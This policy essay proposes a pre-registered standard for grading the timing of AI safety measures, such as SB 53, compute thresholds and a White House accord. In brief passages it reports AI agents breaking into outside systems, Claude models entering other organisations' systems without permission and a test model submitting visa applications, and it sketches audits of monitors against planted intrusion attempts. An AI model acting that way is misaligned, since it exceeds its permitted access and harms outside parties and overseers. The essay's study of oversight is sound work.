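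The law's trigger was therefore close to proof of harm, although its purpose was to give warning. Lawmakers had removed other safeguards. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, they responded to opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions.

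The hack is a warning with a known date, and the responses to it are dated too. On 24 August Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI wanted changes to a law it had opposed. On 18 September Newsom ordered new safety rules, which revive parts of the bill he vetoed, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 November his office published recommendations for state safety standards, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the press release, quotes him as saying that California "isn't waiting until it is too late", but he doesn't say what would count as too late. The November proposals are still only recommendations, so there is no response date yet.

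The table sets out who decides in each case, and what anyone must examine afterwards.

| Device | Trigger | Who decides that it is met | What someone must later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | A model reaches a dangerous capability | The company | The framework itself, where the company promises this or a law requires it |
| SB 53, frontier duties | Training compute, plus revenue for the main duties | The developer, subject to state enforcement | The definitions, every year from 2027 |
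| SB 53, incident reports | A listed kind of incident | The developer, then a state office | The incidents, in an annual summary |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Training compute, or a decision by the Commission | The developer notifies; the Commission can overrule | The Act as a whole, periodically |
| EU high-risk rules | A date | Nobody, but lawmakers can change it | The Act as a whole, periodically |

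None of the reviews in the last column has to ask whether a measure came too early or too late.

### Computing power as a trigger

Both the EU and California use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, as a trigger. It is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and two people with the same records will get the same number. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 calls a model "frontier" above 10²⁶, and counts later rounds of training as well as the first.

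A compute threshold is useful only as long as it tracks what models can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used under 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Most of those models therefore fall below the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic may still have the duties the law places on developers, since one model above the threshold is enough to trigger them, but the law does not require a safety report for each smaller model the company releases.

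Better algorithms explain the mismatch. If developers become a times more efficient every year, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability after t years is:

compute needed = original compute ÷ aᵗ

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that first required 10²⁶ operations would require about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 3 × 10²⁴ after two years. The requirement would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A fixed threshold therefore catches the largest projects of the day but gradually lets through models as capable as those it was written for.

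The EU Act allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new law and designate models below it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter, but the legislature has to enact them because it removed the Attorney General's power to make them. The warning about this flaw came by September 2024 at the latest, when Newsom mentioned dangerous smaller models in his veto message. Kaplan's figure makes the evidence public four weeks before the first review is due. Anthropic knew the figure earlier, and outsiders could have known it too if any law had required developers to disclose their training compute.

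The disclosure may matter even more for treaties. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing centres, because a smaller, unmonitored one might be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so the strongest ones could still have used more compute. Nesov thinks the compute needed for the more dangerous abilities is what matters, and nobody has published that figure.

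In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different trigger, based on "loss" in pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so. Laboratories would agree on levels of loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives some of Kaplan's evidence. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement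 learning, which has its own risks.

Kaplan would combine measures of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does itself. These measures track the danger more closely, but the companies hold the evidence. In November 2026 METR published an outside assessment of the last measure, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

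Ethyl had a similar right over the Bureau of Mines' papers in 1924. METR had better terms, because it could state its overall conclusions freely, reveal that Anthropic had made cuts, and describe what kind of evidence was missing. But a grader in 2040 will need the evidence itself. Either a promise of eventual release or a sealed copy held by a third party would greatly help that grader without helping Anthropic's competitors now. Anthropic has also begun to publish its own figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. If the company repeats these measurements on fixed dates, graders will be able to see what it knew and when.

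### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI has already been judged to have responded too early to a technology's risks. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released only a version about a twelfth of the size and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and of making its results hard to check.

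OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019, along with a report on what it had learned, and the full model on 5 November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, describes the studies that outside partners carried out in the meantime. Some tested how convincing readers found the model's text, and others tested whether extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

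The absence of misuse during the nine months when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 proves little, because few people had the model. The years afterwards are more informative, as they were for recombinant DNA, because anyone could download GPT-2 and no wave of harm traceable to it followed. By the outcome standard, OpenAI was overcautious about this model. Withholding it also had limited power to prevent harm, because in August 2019 two graduate students published a copy of similar size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

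The delay looks better under the decision standard. A company can end a delay whenever it likes, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have a copy. Some researchers lost nine months of access to one model, so even a small probability of serious misuse justified the delay. OpenAI also followed a good process. It set a review date, kept to it, and paid attention to what others found. However, it did not say how much misuse would have stopped the next release, so if a few spammers had adopted the medium-sized model in July, OpenAI's critics and defenders could both have claimed that the result proved them right.

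### Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted a higher standard of alignment (roughly, how reliably the model does what its makers intend) and better security for the model's files. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

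A day later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a different estimate. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports what the group's model predicts for the delay and for "waiting periods", during which a company may not use a new model for AI research.

| Measure | Median effect in the group's model |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
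| A company waits 14 days before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| The same, with a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week delay thus gains time equal to about 6% of its length. A waiting period postpones full automation of AI research by roughly two-thirds of the period's length or more, and automation of nearly all office work by more than the period's full length. The last row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so a small number helps its case. But it published its method for readers to try, and says the figure of 2 to 3 days is probably slightly too low.

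Amodei measures the delay against Anthropic's lead over competitors, which the delay reduces. Lifland measures it by how much it postpones dangerous systems, which is one benefit. Lifland's figure leaves out the main benefit Amodei claimed, which was time to improve security and alignment. Estimating that benefit would require comparing the company's defences in January with what they would have been if training had begun in November.

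Amodei and Lifland also disagree about whether a short delay can be enough. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small, and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks doing so would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. A grader who accepts Lifland's view will call almost any response in 2026 late, while one who accepts Amodei's will judge a short delay to be prompt or even early.

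Neither verdict, too early or too late, can rest on a date when the evidence became sufficient. The passage announcing the delay gives its length and purpose, but not the level of security or alignment that the company lacked in November and must reach by January. If pretraining starts on time, outsiders won't know from the essay whether Anthropic met its higher standard or only reached the end of the six weeks. The 14-day waiting period is easier to check, because anyone with access to the company's records can count the days.

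### How far the older cases carry over

The older cases moved more slowly. English judges gave employers two years to act on new knowledge about noise, and the same allowance was fair for a dust limit. In AI, several generations of models can be released in two years. California's legislature passed SB 53 a year after the veto, which is quick for a law, yet within a year of signing it Newsom was ordering work on its replacement. Judging AI regulators by a two-year deadline would excuse nearly everything they do, while a two-month deadline would require rules that nobody has had time to test. A fair deadline has to be based on how quickly competent authorities have acted in emergencies, and it will be different for an order to shut down one model than for a technical standard that covers a whole industry.

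Some harms are discovered sooner than others. Asbestos took decades to cause cancer, but when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, their developers and victims found out while the models responsible were still in use. Governments therefore had less reason to wait before responding, and less excuse for being surprised by another such incident.

There is no comparable feedback on the harms people fear most, such as losing control of a very capable system, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it was for recombinant DNA. The K-12 bacterium of 1982 was essentially the one biologists had tested in 1975, so they learned more about it with each safe year. An AI developer replaces its model every few months with one that can do more, so a year without disaster is only weak evidence that the next will be safe. For these harms, a grader should give less weight to reassuring experience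 with AI than NIH rightly gave to experience with bacteria.

How easily a company can withdraw an AI model depends on how it released it. If customers reach the model through the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it within hours. If they can download it, the company can't get the copies back, just as a factory couldn't collect the CFC-12 it had sold in spray cans. The loss from waiting, and therefore the bar for action, can differ greatly between two models with identical abilities. Yet most triggers now in force, such as capability thresholds and counts of operations, apply equally to hosted and downloadable models, although a late response couldn't undo the release of a downloadable one.

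## Writing the standard before the outcome is known

None of the AI deadlines so far came with a written test of whether the deadline was right. There is still time to write that test for one of the newest. On 29 September 2026 leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Nobody yet knows whether they will meet these deadlines or what harm might come in the meantime, so a test written now can't be fitted to the result.

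Such a standard needs eight parts:

1. the decision under review, and who makes it;
2. a dated archive of the evidence;
3. the bar for action, with the cost and loss figures behind it;
4. results that would count as too early and as too late;
5. forecasts, recorded before the events;
6. independent graders, with their names published;
7. dates for grading;
8. rules for amending any of this.

### How earlier attempts fared

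Medical researchers have the most practice at committing to a standard in advance. Since 2005 the leading medical journals have refused to publish a new clinical trial unless the researchers publicly registered it beforehand, along with the main outcome they would measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large American trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal for these trials. Better routine care may explain part of the drop, because it is harder for a new drug to beat, but researchers could also no longer pick whichever outcome looked best.

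Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the paper. Ben Goldacre's team at Oxford checked 67 trials from five leading journals, and in 58 of them the published outcomes differed enough from the planned ones to need a correction. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals printed 23 of the letters.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The American Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. Under Britain's emergency Coronavirus Act of 2020, MPs voted every six months on its temporary powers, but they could only keep or drop the whole package. A sunset clause forces a vote but doesn't set a criterion for it, so a legislature can renew a law without learning whether it worked.

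Officials conducting a post-implementation review also have set questions to answer. Britain's asbestos regulations of 2012 require the minister to report at least every five years on whether the rules meet their objectives, whether the objectives remain appropriate, and whether less regulation would achieve them. The Health and Safety Executive published reviews in 2017 and 2022. The regulations do not require the minister to report on whether more regulation would achieve the objectives better or whether the rules came in time.

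The Montreal Protocol's reviews have had more effect because its members can act on them quickly. Governments must reassess the controls at least every four years, after expert panels have reported. They can then tighten the limits on chemicals already under the treaty, by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the change binds every member without new ratification. The panels have never had to judge whether earlier cuts came on time, but they publish the data others would need to do so.

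Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, is the closest precedent, because researchers judged the policy while governments were still making it. In 2008 Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who also compiled the list of regulatory false positives, worked with Andrew Maynard and Anders Baun on *Late lessons from early warnings for nanotechnology*. They compared governments' conduct with the European Environment Agency's twelve lessons and concluded that governments had learned something from the past but were in danger of repeating old and harmful mistakes. Earlier that year, researchers had reported that long carbon nanotubes, injected into the abdomens of mice, did damage like that of asbestos fibres.

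The grade came early enough to be useful, but it changed little. In 2013 the same four, with Diana Bowman, wrote that decision-makers had yet to deal with many of the shortcomings in law and research. European rules requiring companies to submit safety data specific to nanomaterials did not apply until 2020. The twelve lessons may have been part of the problem. The agency's editors attached no figures or dates to them, so a government could dispute any grade. The editors had also drawn the lessons from 14 late responses, so no government could fail by acting too early.

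### The decision under review

A grader needs a description of the decision narrow enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed is broad. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

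The September text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the five deadlines that the White House published in December. The last column of the table shows what a grader would have to add to each.

| Deadline | Commitment | What a grader has to add |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who is on it, and whom it can overrule |
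| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's access, scope and first reporting date |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | A date for each control |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | A published text, and at least one control that the auditor has checked against it |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | A firm date, since a company that only aims to meet has kept its word even if it doesn't |

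The worked example dates the response from the day when an outside auditor has given findings to the board committee and the company has fixed or answered them. It does not use the date the auditor was hired, because a signed contract reduces no harm and, as Stan points out, the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish.

The auditor's access matters as much as the date. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is one of the firms OpenAI has since engaged, so it benefits from this argument, but the chronology supports it. An auditor who examined only finished models would comply with the wording of the accord without reducing that risk.

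The six companies decide whom to hire and what their standards require, so they should be graded on both. The White House should be graded separately for waiting nine weeks to set dates and for leaving them voluntary. Two of the companies acted before the dates existed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the evaluation group METR was getting "employee-like access", and OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The December deadline required little new of either company, so a grader should credit it only for what the companies would not have done anyway.

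### A dated archive

An archive for this decision would hold every document that bears on the risk, filed under the date when each decision-maker could first have read it. A start might look like this:

- January 2025: METR argues that models can be dangerous before companies release them.
- August 2026: Meta joins OpenAI and Anthropic in reporting that its models had reached beyond their test environments.
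- September 2026: Anthropic reports the last of four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission.
- October 2026: according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, a State Department spokesman says that an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, which prompted the first action by the government's AI task force.

Someone has to be able to prove that nobody added or removed a document later. Researchers have a simple way to do this. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers posted their decision rule in a public code repository before running the experiments it governed. Anyone can check the order in the repository's record. They also logged three amendments there, including one that corrected inconsistencies in their plan.

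The case for a public archive is that anybody can dispute it. But companies will not publish incident logs or security details, and an archive without them would repeat the problem with leaded petrol, where the maker held the evidence. The practical compromise is a public index that lists the title, date and owner of each private document, while a third party keeps the text sealed until a grading date. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a published register of a laboratory's decisions and a map of who has the power to make them, which would fit into such an index. The register would give competitors information about governance, which helps them much less than information about capabilities.

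### The bar and the verdicts it gives

The bar is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Nobody has published either figure for the accord, so every number in this part is illustrative. Suppose auditors, internal teams and staff time cost the six companies a total of $300 million a year. The danger is that within a year one of their models escapes its developer's control and does serious damage outside. Suppose audits with good access would prevent 10% of that damage.

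The probability comes from a panel of forecasters. Suppose they put it at 2% on the evidence available in January 2025 and at 12% on the evidence available in August 2026, after three companies had reported incidents. The January 2025 figure is less reliable because the panel has to reconstruct it now, knowing what happened next. Writing a standard in advance can guard against this hindsight only for evidence that arrives afterward.

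The fair time to implement is four months, which is about OpenAI's own pace. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September, the company signed agreements in November, and one assessor planned to start a six-week pilot in early December. Suppose the first findings reach the board committees by the end of January 2027, when the committees aim to meet. Under the standard, anything within two months of the due date counts as in good time, because the probabilities and the fair time are no more exact than that.

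| Loss if the danger is real | Bar | Evidence sufficient | Response due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 1% | January 2025 | May 2025 | 20 months late |
| $50 billion | 6% | August 2026 | December 2026 | 1 month late, so in good time |
| $10 billion | 30% | Not yet | No date | Too early, or unjustified |

The three verdicts rest on the same events and probabilities. They differ only in the estimated loss, which changes the bar. Someone who thinks a runaway model could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage will say the companies acted too late, while someone who expects a costly nuisance will say they acted too early. If both write down their loss figures now, neither can adjust them after seeing whether 2027 was quiet.

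The middle row also depends on the response date. Lateness is zero if a grader dates the response to the auditor's hiring in December, but six months if the grader uses the auditor's first report in June 2027, which changes the verdict to "too late".

A narrow audit is harder to justify than a slow one. If auditors see only finished models, they might prevent 2% of the damage instead of 10%. At the same cost and with a loss of $50 billion, the probability of that loss would have to be 30%, rather than 6%, to justify the audit. The panel's estimate of 12% is then too low. A company that limits its auditor's access therefore weakens the case for having one.

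"Too early" needs as clear a definition as "too late". Under this standard, the companies acted too early if they committed themselves while the panel's probability was below the bar and it passed the bar later by more than the margin. If the probability is still below the bar on the last grading date, the measure was unjustified. As the recombinant DNA case showed, a year without incidents would not establish that the measure was either too early or unjustified.

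The standard must also name the person who declares that the evidence has met it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action. Climate negotiators have had this problem, and AI developers' thresholds differ a lot, with no reliable way to confirm that a model has passed one. Bengio and colleagues, describing developers' existing if-then commitments, report that several companies announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. "Cannot rule out" is a much lower bar than "probably has", and if the standard doesn't specify which applies, people can choose afterwards.

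### Forecasts on the record

The swine flu advisers gave their odds to interviewers only after the pandemic had failed to appear. Forecasters who write theirs down beforehand can't misremember them, and others can score them. The usual method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a score above 0.25 is worse than expressing no view.

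Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), but a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain that it will happen.

Below, two imaginary forecasters answer four questions about the accord. Both the forecasts and the results are invented.

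| Event | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Result | A's penalty | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six companies name an outside auditor by 31 December | 95% | 60% | Yes | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| At least four publish minimum standards by 31 January | 80% | 30% | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| One of the six reports another break-in by its models by 30 June | 30% | 80% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| An outside auditor publishes an unfavourable finding by 30 June | 40% | 50% | No | 0.16 | 0.25 |
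| **Brier score** | | | | **0.32** | **0.14** |

Forecaster A trusted the companies and did worse than chance. On these results, the panel should give B more weight when it next estimates the danger, but A would have beaten B, with a score of 0.17 to 0.24, if four companies had published their standards on time. Four questions are too few to rank forecasters. A useful record needs dozens, so it makes sense to start with small events that resolve within months.

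The Brier score is poorly suited to evaluating forecasts of catastrophes. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099 and one who says 0% can expect 0.0100. It would take centuries of forecasts to tell them apart, yet if the threshold for acting were 0.5%, they would give opposite advice. A reputation earned by forecasting ordinary events may not carry over fully to unprecedented ones.

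### A written stopping rule

Forecasts help estimate the size of the danger, but a company or regulator also has to decide, as test results come in one by one, when it has seen enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a method for this during the Second World War, when the American armed forces wanted to test batches of munitions without firing more than necessary.

The tester compares two hypotheses. After each result, the tester updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far if the danger is real, divided by their probability if it isn't. The ratio starts at 1. Before the first test, the tester chooses how often to accept a false alarm (acting when there is no danger) and how often to accept a miss (standing down when there is one). With 20% for false alarms and 5% for misses, the rule is:

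- act when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.05) ÷ 0.20 = 4.75;
- stand down when it falls to 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.0625, or about 0.06;
- otherwise run another test.

An auditor under the accord could use this to check a company's monitoring. The auditor sets up an AI agent that tries to reach a system it should stay out of, and sees whether the monitors catch it. Suppose, for illustration, that sound monitoring misses 10% of such attempts and weak monitoring misses 30%. Each miss then multiplies the ratio by 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, and each catch multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78.

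| Attempt | Result | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | 0.78 | Continue |
| 2 | Missed | 2.33 | Continue |
| 3 | Caught | 1.81 | Continue |
| 4 | Missed | 5.44 | Act |

"Act" has to mean something definite, such as taking the model out of internal use until the company has repaired its monitoring. If the monitors catch every attempt, the auditor can end the test without acting after 12. On average, the test ends after about 20 attempts if the monitoring is sound and about 12 if it is weak. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 28 for the same protection. A single result can push the ratio well past the line, so the true rate of false alarms in this example is about 13% rather than 20%.

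The error rates determine how fast the rule works. If they were swapped, to 5% for false alarms and 20% for misses, the tester would have to wait for a ratio of 16, and the two misses above would not be enough. Setting them at 20% for false alarms and 5% for misses treats a miss as the worse mistake, which is reasonable when a false alarm leads to a few weeks of repairs.

Wald's lines ignore both the starting probability and the size of the loss. If the auditor begins with a 30% belief that the monitoring is weak, a ratio of 4.75 raises it to 67%, and 0.0625 lowers it to about 3%. A regulator whose bar for acting is 40% should act at a ratio of about 1.6, well before 4.75, and a miss on the first attempt would be enough to reach it. The bar is the better guide where people agree on the losses and the starting probability. Wald's rule is for people who can't agree on those but can agree on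 how often they're willing to be wrong.

The auditor also has to vary the attempts, since later catches prove little if the company learns what the attempts look like. When the company replaces the model, the ratio goes back to 1, because the earlier results came from the old model.

### Graders, dates and amendments

Government officials have the best access to the evidence on the accord, but they set the deadlines. Evaluators understand the technology best, but some work under the agreements being judged. METR, for example, assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can provide useful evidence but is unsuited to judging whether those companies hired it in time. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. At a minimum, graders should own no equity in any of the six companies and take no pay from them.

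The accord's panel could, for example, consist of a retired aviation accident investigator, an auditor from another industry and a statistician. The investigator and the auditor would grade separately, and the statistician would publish how far they agreed. None of the three should be one of the forecasters, because someone who predicted that the companies would be late would want to be proved right. Graders of an old case can be kept from knowing the outcome by disguising the case, but that isn't possible here, so the panel should grade the companies' decisions before any outcome is clear.

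That is why the dates matter. The illustrative schedule has three:

- 15 February 2027, for the process: did the companies do what they promised, and does the archive exist? By then the government's AI task force should also be near the end of the 120 days in Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
- 31 January 2028, for the decision: was the evidence sufficient when the companies acted, given the figures recorded in 2026?
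- 31 January 2032, for the outcome: what harm occurred, and how much would another date have changed?

Grading only at a late date would leave the graders judging the decision with five years of hindsight, while grading only at an early date would miss any harm that is slow to appear. The graders should publish on these dates even if nothing has gone wrong, since holding inquiries only after disasters gives a skewed record.

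The standard will need changes, because some of its figures will turn out to be unreasonable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers plan for this, including ways to replace a metric as well as move its threshold. Under a good rule for amendments, whoever makes a change gives a date and a reason, the old text stays public, the change applies only to evidence that arrives after it, and the graders report the verdict under both versions. The last condition matters most, because nobody gains much by softening a threshold if the original grade still appears beside the new one.

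### Ways the standard could fail

Companies have already changed promises about AI before carrying them out. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the November programme was much narrower. Assessors could not read the company's internal messages, and one firm had to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time.

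Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, notes in his commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as its way of meeting the accord and left out Altman's earlier pledge. He finds OpenAI's claim plausible, and still welcomes the programme because nobody forced it on the company. So OpenAI can meet the accord, the weaker standard, while failing to meet Altman's pledge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how laboratories generally write their own commitments and revise them alone, and how one laboratory's decision to relax its rules gives its rivals a reason to follow. An archive of dated versions lets readers see such changes, which they would miss if they had only the latest text.

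Companies can also meet an indicator without reducing the danger. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord leaves open who may audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might pay a firm to review controls it had helped design, or choose a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord. Warning signs are a scope that shrinks from one audit to the next, or repeated clean reports from a company whose monitors do badly in the planted attempts.

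If the indicator is the number of incidents, a company can lower it by not looking for them. Comparing the company's log with an independent search can reveal this. Suppose a company logs 20 incidents in six months, an independent auditor finds 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The auditor found a quarter of the incidents the company logged. If the auditor was equally good at finding the ones the company missed, the auditor's 10 are a quarter of the total, so there were 40 incidents and the company logged half of them.

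Secrecy is harder to deal with because some of it is legitimate. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one six-week assessment. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, takes no payment and controls its own report. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo Research is right about where the Hugging Face hack began, the public won't see results about the kind of model that matters most.

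The agreement includes some protection. Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, publish which requests the company refused, and disclose any effect the restrictions had on its conclusions. Graders could treat a rising share of refusals as a bad sign, along with any change in their verdict after reading the unredacted report. A standard for the accord should therefore require that graders either receive that report by a fixed date or mark their verdict as provisional.

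Bias among graders with a stake in the result is the easiest failure to hide, since a biased grade looks like any other. A grader can have a stake without being paid. An evaluator that works for free may hope for a larger contract later, and a campaigner's case may depend on the companies having been late. Each grader should declare such interests before the first grading date and publish an individual grade. Readers can then see whether graders with ties to the companies consistently call the response prompt while the others call it late, and an outsider can repeat the grading from the same archive.
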